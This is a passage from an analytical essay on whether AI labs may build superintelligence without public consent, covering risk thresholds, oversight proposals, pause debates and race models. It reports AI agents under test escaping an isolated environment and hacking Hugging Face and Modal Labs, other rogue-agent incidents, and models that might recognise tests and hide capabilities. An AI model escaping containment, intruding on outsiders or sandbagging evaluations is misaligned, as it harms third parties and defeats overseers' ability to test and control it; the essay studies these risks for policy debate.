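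The case for a ban is stronger when the risk is repeated. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person name a "Faust parameter", the highest risk of extinction at which they would still let AI development continue, and gave 2% as his own. Häggström warns against applying this figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a separate 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving would be about 49% after 35 releases (0.98³⁵) and about 5% after 150. Extinction would then be close to foreseeable in Endörfer's sense, although no single release made it so. The risk may not stay constant, since safety methods could improve or models could become more dangerous, but a company that judges each model in isolation will overlook the cumulative risk.

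### Ten percent beside the limits for dams and reactors

Regulators have set numerical guidelines for the risk they will tolerate from other large projects. The US Army Corps of Engineers' guideline for existing dams is that the person most at risk should face no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmarks for a reactor are 1 in 10,000 per year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 per year for a large early release of radioactivity.

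To compare these with a 10% risk of extinction, suppose that the 10% is spread evenly over ten years. The yearly risk r then satisfies

(1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.9

which makes r about 1.05%, or 1 in 95.

| Event | Tolerated chance per year | How many times greater 1.05% is |
|---|---|---|
| Death of the person most at risk from a dam | 1 in 10,000 | about 105 |
| Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 | about 105 |
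| Large early release from a reactor | 1 in 100,000 | about 1,050 |

A person would have to live below a dam with the maximum risk allowed by the guideline for about 1,050 years to face a 10% chance of dying from it. To meet the same guideline over ten years, the developers of superintelligence would have to cut the total risk from 10% to about 0.1%.

Even this comparison is generous to the developers, because regulators usually demand lower probabilities when more people could die. The US Bureau of Reclamation's guideline for its dams is an average of no more than 0.001 deaths per dam per year. A failure that would kill 1,000 people should therefore have at most a one-in-a-million chance per year. For eight billion deaths, the limit would be about 1 in 8 trillion per year. The rule wasn't written for extinction, and applying it that far would probably forbid many ordinary activities. Häggström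 is also cautious about such calculations. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone works out at 8,000 deaths on average, which Häggström takes seriously but does not treat as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about how to weigh tiny chances of enormous harm. That disagreement doesn't apply to a chance as large as 10%.

The weak point in this argument is the 10% risk estimate. Engineers estimate the risk from a dam or reactor using records of past failures and tests of individual parts, but nobody can do this for superintelligence. Someone who puts the total risk below 0.1% could accept the rest of the argument and still allow the work to continue.

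Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small, and he thinks their safety tests cannot show this. No set of tests covers everything users will try. A capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Developers also have to run the model to test it, so the danger begins before they have the results.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its tests, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED.

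Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models, but it had to rebuild the compromised machines and bring in outside investigators, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. It did not yet know whose AI had attacked it. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21. Fortune (2026) reported that Modal Labs, another technology company, said OpenAI's agent had reached it too.

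California sued OpenAI over the attack on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that this makes it a "public nuisance" under state law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta called it "only one of 80 known incidents" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

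OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published detailed reports since the attack, including independent ones, and strengthened its safeguards.

Hugging Face and its users had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, so the incident supports the premise that the risks of this work fall on outsiders. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody died and repairs, payments and court orders can deal with most of the damage. If Bonta's count of 80 incidents is right, smaller harms of this kind are foreseeable both by Endörfer's test and in the state's view, and a developer who goes on testing should expect to compensate the victims. A lawsuit four months later is a workable remedy for a stolen password, but it would not be available after a harm that destroyed the courts.

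On November 12, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that they want a judge to bar the companies from developing more capable systems, and to bar AI from directing research into such systems by itself. The complaint relies on warnings from the companies' own executives, much as the philosophical argument does. It lists recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence among practices it calls unlawful under California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No court had ruled on these claims when the suit became public.

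### Objections

**Using AI is a way of consenting to it.** ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and nobody forced them to sign up. The journalist Sigal Samuel, who argued in Vox in 2024 that AI companies should seek the public's permission, replies that many users know little about AI's costs, and that some use AI only because they would fall behind at work without it. She adds that agreeing to use a chatbot is different from agreeing to a machine that surpasses everyone, since a person might welcome AI that predicts the shapes of proteins and want nothing more general.

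Samuel's last reply is the most convincing because it holds even for well-informed enthusiasts. Another problem with the objection is that even if every ChatGPT user did consent to superintelligence, they couldn't consent for the billions of non-users who would face the same risk.

**Requiring everyone's consent would give everyone a veto.** One landowner could then stop a railway, and one person anywhere could stop superintelligence forever. Häggström concedes this and, drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, accepts that medical informed consent, where each patient can refuse, doesn't suit projects that affect whole societies. A veto for everyone would halt technological progress, but anything less leaves some people unable to opt out.

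Häggström asks instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. This avoids the veto but weakens the original principle. If 60% of voters approve the project, the other 40% face a chance of death that they voted against, which is close to what the argument was meant to condemn. Their protection has to come from the other half of the principle, which requires a justification they could accept. The Statement on Superintelligence would protect them better than a referendum alone, because it demands scientific consensus on safety.

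**Elected governments already consent for their citizens.** Voters don't approve each new reactor or vaccine, and governments hand many decisions to unelected central banks and regulators. Rost explains that such delegation is acceptable because the people who hand over a power can watch how others use it, judge the results and take it back. But supervisors might be unable to do any of this with a superintelligence that far outperformed them, because it would understand them much better than they understood it.

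Rost writes about AI that holds governing authority, so the point barely applies to a powerful system that only answers chemistry questions in a locked laboratory. It matters if the system might gain power that people could not recover, because a government elected for four years would then be making a decision that no later government could reverse. Rost also draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree whenever someone has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that power goes unused. By Pettit's standard, a government would be giving away its citizens' freedom even if the superintelligence treated them well.

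So the objection succeeds only where a government can still inspect and stop a project after approving it.

Developers would need people's consent to build superintelligence even if informed people would probably give it. Bostrom's calculation suggests that someone who cares mainly about living longer should accept a large risk, and Aaronson would accept a 2% risk partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Some supporters of invention add that the public rarely knows what it wants until it sees it. But only when a patient can't answer, for example because he is unconscious, may doctors rely on a prediction that he would agree, and the public can be asked.

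The public can give or refuse consent, and Häggström cites polls suggesting that most people in the West would rather slow AI development. Samuel accepts that voters shouldn't decide technical details but thinks they are competent to say whether certain kinds of AI should exist. The printing press arrived without a vote, as Samuel notes, but nobody thought it might kill everyone. A developer confident that informed people would agree has little reason to avoid asking them.

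**Future people cannot be asked for consent.** They will live with the results for longer than anyone alive today. Nuclear waste and most other lasting decisions also affect people who can't be asked, so this alone can't forbid a project. But consent therefore can't be the whole standard, and the effects on people not yet born have to be justified in some other way.

Häggström is wary of resting much of the case on future people. On Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ possible future people, even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of ten billion lives. But that total depends on people who may never exist, and Häggström thinks the danger to people already alive is enough to make the case. Future people also matter in a simpler way. The next generation can still decide to build superintelligence if this one waits, but it would have no such choice, and might not exist, if this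 one built it and lost control.

**Refusing also imposes a risk.** People are dying of diseases that a superintelligence might cure, and they haven't consented to a ban. This is the most difficult objection because it applies the argument's own demand for consent to the ban. A common reply is that creating a danger is worse than failing to remove one. Someone who refuses to gamble with a neighbour's life, for example, did not cause the neighbour's cancer. But a government that bans superintelligence also stops other people from trying to help. Not having pushed a drowning person in would be a poor excuse for holding back a competent rescuer.

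A better reply is that building superintelligence to save the sick might kill everyone, so everyone should have a say in whether to try. The sick would be included, and could argue and vote for going ahead. A ban on superintelligence also need not stop researchers from using narrower AI to look for cures, which many signatories of the statement say they want. Still, some patients who might otherwise have lived would die during the wait. Supporters of a temporary ban would have to justify it despite those deaths, and do so again each time they extended it.

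## The case for building under public oversight

Some people think companies should be allowed to keep building more capable AI as long as outsiders can inspect the work, set conditions on it and stop it. They agree with the supporters of public consent that a developer has no right to decide alone how much danger everyone else will face. But they don't think the public has to approve superintelligence before anyone works towards it, because democracies already allow other dangerous work under less strict conditions.

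### How democracies delegate dangerous work

The public oversees aircraft design through a government agency, without voting on each design. The manufacturer applies to the agency, whose engineers check the design against safety rules. The agency can refuse the design, demand changes or, years later, ground every aircraft of that type. If the agency does its job badly, courts can overturn its decisions, legislators can rewrite its powers, and voters can replace the legislators. Governments license nuclear reactors and medicines in much the same way.

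The delegation argument rests on the conditions Rost described. A government may expose citizens to a risk they never individually accepted, but only while they can review the decision and take the power back. So delegation fails if the agency cannot understand the work, or if nobody can undo a mistake.

In June 2026 Dario Amodei proposed treating AI like aircraft. The Decoder reports that he wants qualified outsiders to test every model for its ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, for loss of control, and for automated research that could hasten those dangers. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wanted President Trump's existing executive order on AI to make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He worried that such early steps were "at least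 a year out of step" with the technology.

Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, also wants people to judge AI as they judge airlines. "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures," he says in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). But airlines became safe partly because regulators learned from crashes. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, regulators grounded the type worldwide until Boeing had fixed it. If a superintelligence escaped control, people might not be able to shut it down and fix it.

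Oversight of AI would also have to start earlier than oversight of aircraft, inside the company and while the model is still in training. An agency can wait to inspect an aircraft until the manufacturer wants to sell it, because an aircraft in a hangar endangers nobody. But an AI model can pose risks before its release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a company can use a model to help develop its successor long before releasing it.

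### What Anthropic asked for in "When AI builds itself"

The same month, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark set out Anthropic's view of such in-house work in *When AI builds itself*, which describes three ways the work could go. Progress might stall, AI might do most of the research while people choose its direction and judge the results, or AI might begin building its own successors. Favaro and Clark think the evidence points to the second. They are least certain about safety in the third, because small faults in today's models could compound from one generation to the next "until we lose control of them".

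Favaro and Clark want the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Anthropic asked for the means to pause, and said its research institute would help build them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, overstates this as urging an industry-wide pause.

They give two reasons for not simply stopping. A slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. One lab could pause immediately, but they argue that this would mostly change who was in front and "would not create the wider deliberative process that is currently missing".

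Anthropic's terms for slowing down are demanding. Several well-funded labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. Somebody would also have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that cheated could take the lead. Favaro and Clark point out that countries have built checks for other complicated technologies, including under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but that building the infrastructure and trust took decades. If a working system existed and the other leading developers verifiably slowed down, they write, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause".

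This expectation is weaker than a promise and depends on a system nobody has built. The case against pausing alone is also weaker than it appears. Favaro and Clark grant that one lab could do it, and a lab that paused could spend the time on the deliberation they say is missing. Anthropic did promise to organise conversations with policymakers, civil society and other companies, and said outsiders should be involved. Clark told Axios that the best approach was to "socialize the concept" and give people a sense of what was coming, but people who disliked what they heard would still have no way to refuse it.

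OpenAI had taken a different position the day before, arguing that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone — must ultimately determine the rules", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. By late July the two approaches had moved closer. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

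### The appeals of September 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face made these requests more urgent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, to check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Altman and Elon Musk in endorsing the general direction, though he said the details needed work.

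On September 23, Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council. Altman asked for international standards, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for companies and governments to share them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He also said "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons, a way to verify what models can do, and common tests for misuse and loss of control. Britain's foreign secretary backed them, but the White House science adviser rejected any new global structure.

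If governments granted these requests, they would know much more about AI. But none of the specific requests in these two reports would let anyone halt a training run. Amodei's June plan went further than his and Altman's requests to the Security Council, because it called for an agency with the power to block models.

### Why the public must be able to contest decisions

Even a well-informed government may overlook people harmed by its decisions. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the public therefore needs to be able to challenge decisions as well as comment on them. They call governance contestable if it permits such challenges and responds to them.

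Like Lazar and Pascal, they object that a company keeps control of any consultation it runs. Anthropic, for instance, invited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude's behaviour, but a company running such an exercise can leave out anything that threatens its business. Interviews with people who work in AI suggest that commercial labs seldom ask the public what they should build. Polls can also miss a threat that falls mainly on a minority, because it may never worry the majority.

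Cohen and Suzor set three conditions for contestability. First, people must be able to organise, since few individuals have the time or money to take on a large company. Second, organised groups need formal ways to influence and enforce the rules. Third, the law must set limits that courts can apply. In some countries, plaintiffs must also show a concrete injury, which makes it hard to sue over a disaster that has not happened. The nonprofits that asked a California court in November to stop the leading companies from building more capable systems may face this difficulty.

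Power must also be divided among people who can check each other. OpenAI appeared to meet this condition in 2023, when its nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board did so, but investors and staff soon forced his return. Cohen and Suzor think the board hurt its own case by failing to explain the decision clearly. They also describe how Google and Twitter dissolved their outside advisory boards, and conclude that people who act as a check on a company need protection from arbitrary dismissal and conflicts of interest.

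The last condition is information from a source other than the company, for example from audits that outside groups can join. Embedded evaluators would help, but a company that lets them in voluntarily can also ask them to leave, so by Cohen and Suzor's standard a law should protect their position. The public would also have to learn what the evaluators found.

Cohen and Suzor give the example of Australia's "robodebt" scheme, in which the government used an automated system to claim debts from welfare recipients. Complaints, press coverage, class actions, an ombudsman and finally a royal commission exposed its errors and illegality, but only after many people had received unlawful demands. The government could at least return the money. Cohen and Suzor write mainly about products already in use, for which late correction is still worthwhile. If a system might escape human control, the public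 would have to be able to object before a company trained it.

### Does oversight slow the careful and spare the reckless?

Supporters of the race object that rules restrain only the developers who obey them. On the day Amodei published his September essay, David Sacks, a former Trump official, was among those arguing that a slowdown would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sacks challenged the two companies to slow down on their own. He wrote that their appeals would otherwise look like "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by companies to get rules that favour them.

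Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants more regulation than Sacks does but is also suspicious of a slowdown that would hold every company in its place. Karpf points out that Anthropic is currently winning the AI race, so such a slowdown would protect its lead.

The objection is strongest against voluntary restraint, since a law would bind careless American companies along with careful ones. The known incidents have also come from American companies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Amodei admits to similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called such behaviour "a warning shot to us all".

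Chinese developers are harder to deal with. Amodei concedes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead, and he wants to keep restricting exports to China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States can hold China back in other ways and has enough of a lead for reasonable precautions. Competition with China is therefore not a good reason to reject modest rules, though a pause of several years would need China's agreement.

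In 2026 one American developer slowed down while its main rival was insisting that it had no need to. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it was pausing some model work because its forthcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic had defended its own safeguards only days before, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later Anthropic paused some training too, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. So Anthropic did not simply press ahead while OpenAI held back. This is limited evidence, because both pauses were partial, Anthropic also had its own problem with rogue agents, and the episode doesn't show what China would do.

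The charge of regulatory capture doesn't fit Amodei's proposals very well. A company that wanted to use regulation to protect itself would probably ask for one mild federal law that overrode state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas, and that obeying AI laws should not protect a company from liability. Expensive rules could still benefit a rich company, whatever its motives.

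### Have the companies already decided?

Supporters of public consent say that a company that keeps building while asking for restraint has already made the decision that matters. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 50, when the only safe choice is to stop. After reading Amodei's follow-up essay in November, Häggström changed the offered speed from 50 to 85 km/h.

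A developer can ask for a rule that binds everyone without being hypocritical, even if it doesn't follow that rule alone first. A rich person can likewise vote for higher taxes without paying extra in the meantime. But keeping that money does little harm, whereas a developer that keeps building adds to the danger it is warning about, so it needs a better excuse. The usual one is that competition leaves it no choice. Altman gave up that excuse when he told the Security Council that OpenAI was not locked in a race that prevented it from slowing down, and that it had slowed down unilaterally before.

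The companies' conduct has been mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models within about two weeks of endorsing a slower pace. Anthropic broke no promise, since Amodei had said that pacing would not mean halting training or technical progress, but the releases show how much his proposal allowed. Both companies also took more demanding steps. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for eleven days in the autumn, and Altman postponed its stock market listing, saying the company had too much safety work to do. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators and delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

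Under a new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The law that Amodei proposes would require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Häggström supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. Over six generations, Anthropic's wait would add up to 84 days, and the proposed legal one to between 360 and 540. The real delay would be shorter, because older models could continue the research in the meantime. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His proposed law might provide roughly the lower end of that, but Anthropic's own rule would provide less than three months.

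The critics are largely right about whether to build at all. In June Anthropic said it expected to pause if other developers verifiably did the same. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits. A coordinated pause would delay those benefits too, so his objection also applies to the kind of pause Anthropic had said it expected to join. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, which leaves that judgement with Anthropic. In his September essay, he says society must have a say in how people use the technology, but that is a narrower question than whether anyone should build it.

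The critics are less right about speed and safeguards. Amodei now wants laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If Congress passed them, Anthropic would no longer decide those matters for itself. Anthropic could also give up some of that power without a new law, by signing a contract that let its evaluators halt a training run. Amodei describes the evaluators' job as checking, reporting and advising, so for now they can't force Anthropic to stop.

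## Whether the race leaves its members a choice

Companies that warn about AI while building it usually say that competition leaves them no choice. They could mean that their rivals would race no matter what anyone else did, or that every company would rather wait but none dares to wait alone. In the second case, assurance that the others would wait too might be enough to end the race. Some critics think the race is largely a story told by people who profit from it.

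### A story that serves those who tell it

O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that technology executives describe superintelligence as if it were a natural force, even though it depends on decisions about what to fund and build. An executive who says nobody can stop progress means "you can't stop us". The story attracts investors and researchers, and it gives governments a reason to put off regulation. O'Sullivan adds that researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-twentieth century.

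People can profit from a forecast that is correct, so their motive is weak evidence against it. Past forecasts that missed their dates are a better reason for doubt, but they count for less now that AI has begun to help build the next generation of AI. Amodei writes that this help has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026.

Arbel and Tokson worry that the race story could be self-fulfilling. If the United States spends heavily because it fears China, the Chinese government may see the spending as a threat and respond in kind, confirming the American fear. They add that race talk gives companies "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety.

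Some evidence suggests that American officials assumed more about China's AI ambitions than the facts supported. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes a journalist's criticism that the commission cited no evidence that China was seeking a decisive advantage this way. Mateusz found that, as of early 2025, the Chinese Communist Party treated AI as one major priority among many and cared mostly about particular uses of it.

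But the spending is real, whatever started it. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China has more than 24 gigawatts of data centres and the United States has 56. About 40% of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios. A company that decided the race was a myth would still lose customers if it stopped. The critics have a good case that people made the race and could have done otherwise, but this doesn't show that one company or country can now leave it safely. The spending also doesn't show that anyone is racing to superintelligence, since a data centre can equally well run chatbots.

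### Two games that differ by one number

Game theory gives a more exact way to ask whether a player has a choice. Suppose two developers, or two countries, each decide whether to race or wait. The table shows one player's payoffs.

| | The other waits | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 or 3 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the other player waits. Waiting is then worth 4p on average. If racing alone pays 5, racing is worth

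5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 4p + 1

which is always one more than waiting. Both players therefore race and get 1 each, although they could have had 4 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

If racing alone pays 3, racing is worth

3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1

and waiting is better whenever 4p > 2p + 1, which means whenever p is above 1/2. This is an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma. Two players who trust each other will both wait, and two who don't will both race, even though each would have preferred to wait.

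More generally, if racing alone has a payoff of T, and T is below 4, waiting is better when p, the chance that the other player waits, is greater than 1/(5 − T). The lower T is, the less trust the players need. At T = 2, for example, a player is indifferent when the other has a one-in-three chance of waiting.

In July 2026, Axios called the companies' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone might be safer if all of them slowed down, but any company that slowed alone risked defeat. Both are also true in the assurance game. Telling the two games apart requires knowing what a company would do if it were sure that its rivals had stopped.

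The US Treasury's argument also leaves open whether the United States would pause if China did. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes it as "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If that is correct, p is zero and racing is better in both games.

### What would move the payoff from 5 to 3

Whether the racers have a choice depends most on how likely a lone racer is to lose control of its own AI. Suppose that winning alone is worth 5 if it goes well and 0 if it ends in disaster, and that each player gets 4 if both wait. A 40% chance of disaster lowers the expected payoff of racing alone to 3, so a player who is certain that the other will wait does better by waiting too. At 20% the expected payoff is 4, and even with that certainty the player is indifferent between racing and waiting. These percentages depend on invented payoffs, so they can't be compared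 with estimates of the real risk.

The risk counts against racing only if waiting would reduce it. Amodei thinks waiting would have done little good in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, points out that faster development leaves less time to study AI at each level of ability, and that competition draws people and computing power away from safety research.

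If rivals can copy a discovery within months, a player gains less by racing alone and loses less by waiting while someone else races. In the assurance game, if the payoff for waiting while the other player races were 0.5 instead of 0, the trust a player needs in order to wait would fall from one half to one third.

However, a company may keep most of the profit from winning while everyone shares the danger, so its own payoff from racing alone could be 5 when its country's is 3.

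*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much these incentives speed companies up. In Gan's model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. When they race, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, this would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%. The contest for the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk, averaged over two ways of calculating this share. Most of the rest comes from each lab ignoring the danger it creates for the others.

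When one lab in the model slows to the coordinated pace by itself, its rivals slow part of the way too, contrary to the usual prediction that they would take its place. Gan warns, though, that their response depends on how the prize is divided. The labs slow all the way to that pace if they all publish every discovery immediately, because then nobody can get ahead. In reality, publication would also help foreign rivals. The White House Accord sets no limit on speed, so each lab still has as much to gain from hurrying as before.

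Gan takes the 75% from an illustrative scenario and sets the strength of competition so that the labs race at an assumed speed. The results therefore show what competition could do but can't establish that it is what drives real companies. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest's share falls to 44%.

### When firms can watch each other and respond

Real companies can speed up, slow down and react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that do this while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

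The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as an equivalent constant rate of disaster. If this rate is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a safe pace in the type of equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh mainly study. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable, as in the assurance game. Above 1, permanent racing isn't stable, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

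Below 0.5, the firms earn more when both race than when both hold to a safe pace, because the danger to their profits is too small to justify the delay. They aren't trapped, and the race can continue because they prefer it, so it is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game. People outside the firms could still lose a great deal, since disaster enters the model only as lost profit.

A firm that slows down alone can also lose very little profit. In one example with a disaster rate of 0.9, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate if it slows until its rival catches up, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. Slowing reduces its earnings by only about 1.5%, but that is enough to make it race.

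### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model in which teams cannot choose to wait but can choose how careful to be. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

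A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, so the extra danger costs it ε/n. It stops cutting when the two are equal:

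se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

with s never above 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety, unless everyone is already taking full precautions. A higher µ means more safety, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
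|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, more information makes the race more dangerous. A leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front, while one with a big enough lead can take every precaution. When each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only the weaker teams take risks. Adding teams can then make the race safer if skill matters enough, because the winner is less likely to be weak. At µ = 10 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

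Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, firms find it harder to keep a safe pace when they can hide their newest systems, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. The difference is that teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and can't respond to what they learn. Real developers can respond, so openness probably helps if they have at least a tacit agreement to slow down together. Without one, learning that a rival is close may only make them hurry.

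*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players took more unsafe options when they were losing, which suggests that a trailing team may be as much of a problem as the leader. However, the race was short, the risk fell only on the player who took it, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. The result is a reason to look for the same behaviour in companies, but it is weak evidence that companies behave this way.

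### The Manhattan Trap

Advocates of a national race say that the first country with superintelligence could dominate all others. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument, along with the assumption that governments understand it and act rationally to survive. They argue that racing is extremely dangerous under these same assumptions.

A government that expected to fall permanently under a rival's power would have reason to attack the rival's data centres before the rival finished building its AI. It might steal the technology instead. Good American security would make theft harder and an attack more tempting to China, while poor security would let China keep up by stealing.

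The race would also make the AI harder to control. If capabilities grew slowly, other countries could match them, so only a sudden jump would give one country a decisive advantage. But a sudden jump leaves the least time to work out how to control the system, and losing control would be most dangerous with a system that could defeat every army.

Even a controlled superintelligence could end democracy in the country that built it. Whoever commanded it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, and could use it to carry out a coup. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each government would rather that nobody built superintelligence than win the race. In the terms used above, racing alone is worth less than 4, and governments race only because they expect others to.

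A rational government might still build superintelligence. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, so it goes ahead. It would wait if the chance of China building one fell below 10%.

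Citizens might weigh this differently from their government. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who said of the first atomic test that Nazi slavery would be better than a chance of ending humanity. If a Chinese superintelligence were as likely as an American one to escape control, the chance of extinction would be 2% if the United States waited (10% of 20%) and 10% if it built. Someone who agreed with Compton would want the United States to wait.

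The argument works only against people who accept its assumptions. Mateusz doubts that any lead would be decisive, noting that the United States failed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents. That weakens the case for racing, but it also gives less reason to expect the losing country to attack in desperation. Both countries could instead end up in an expensive standoff like the nuclear one.

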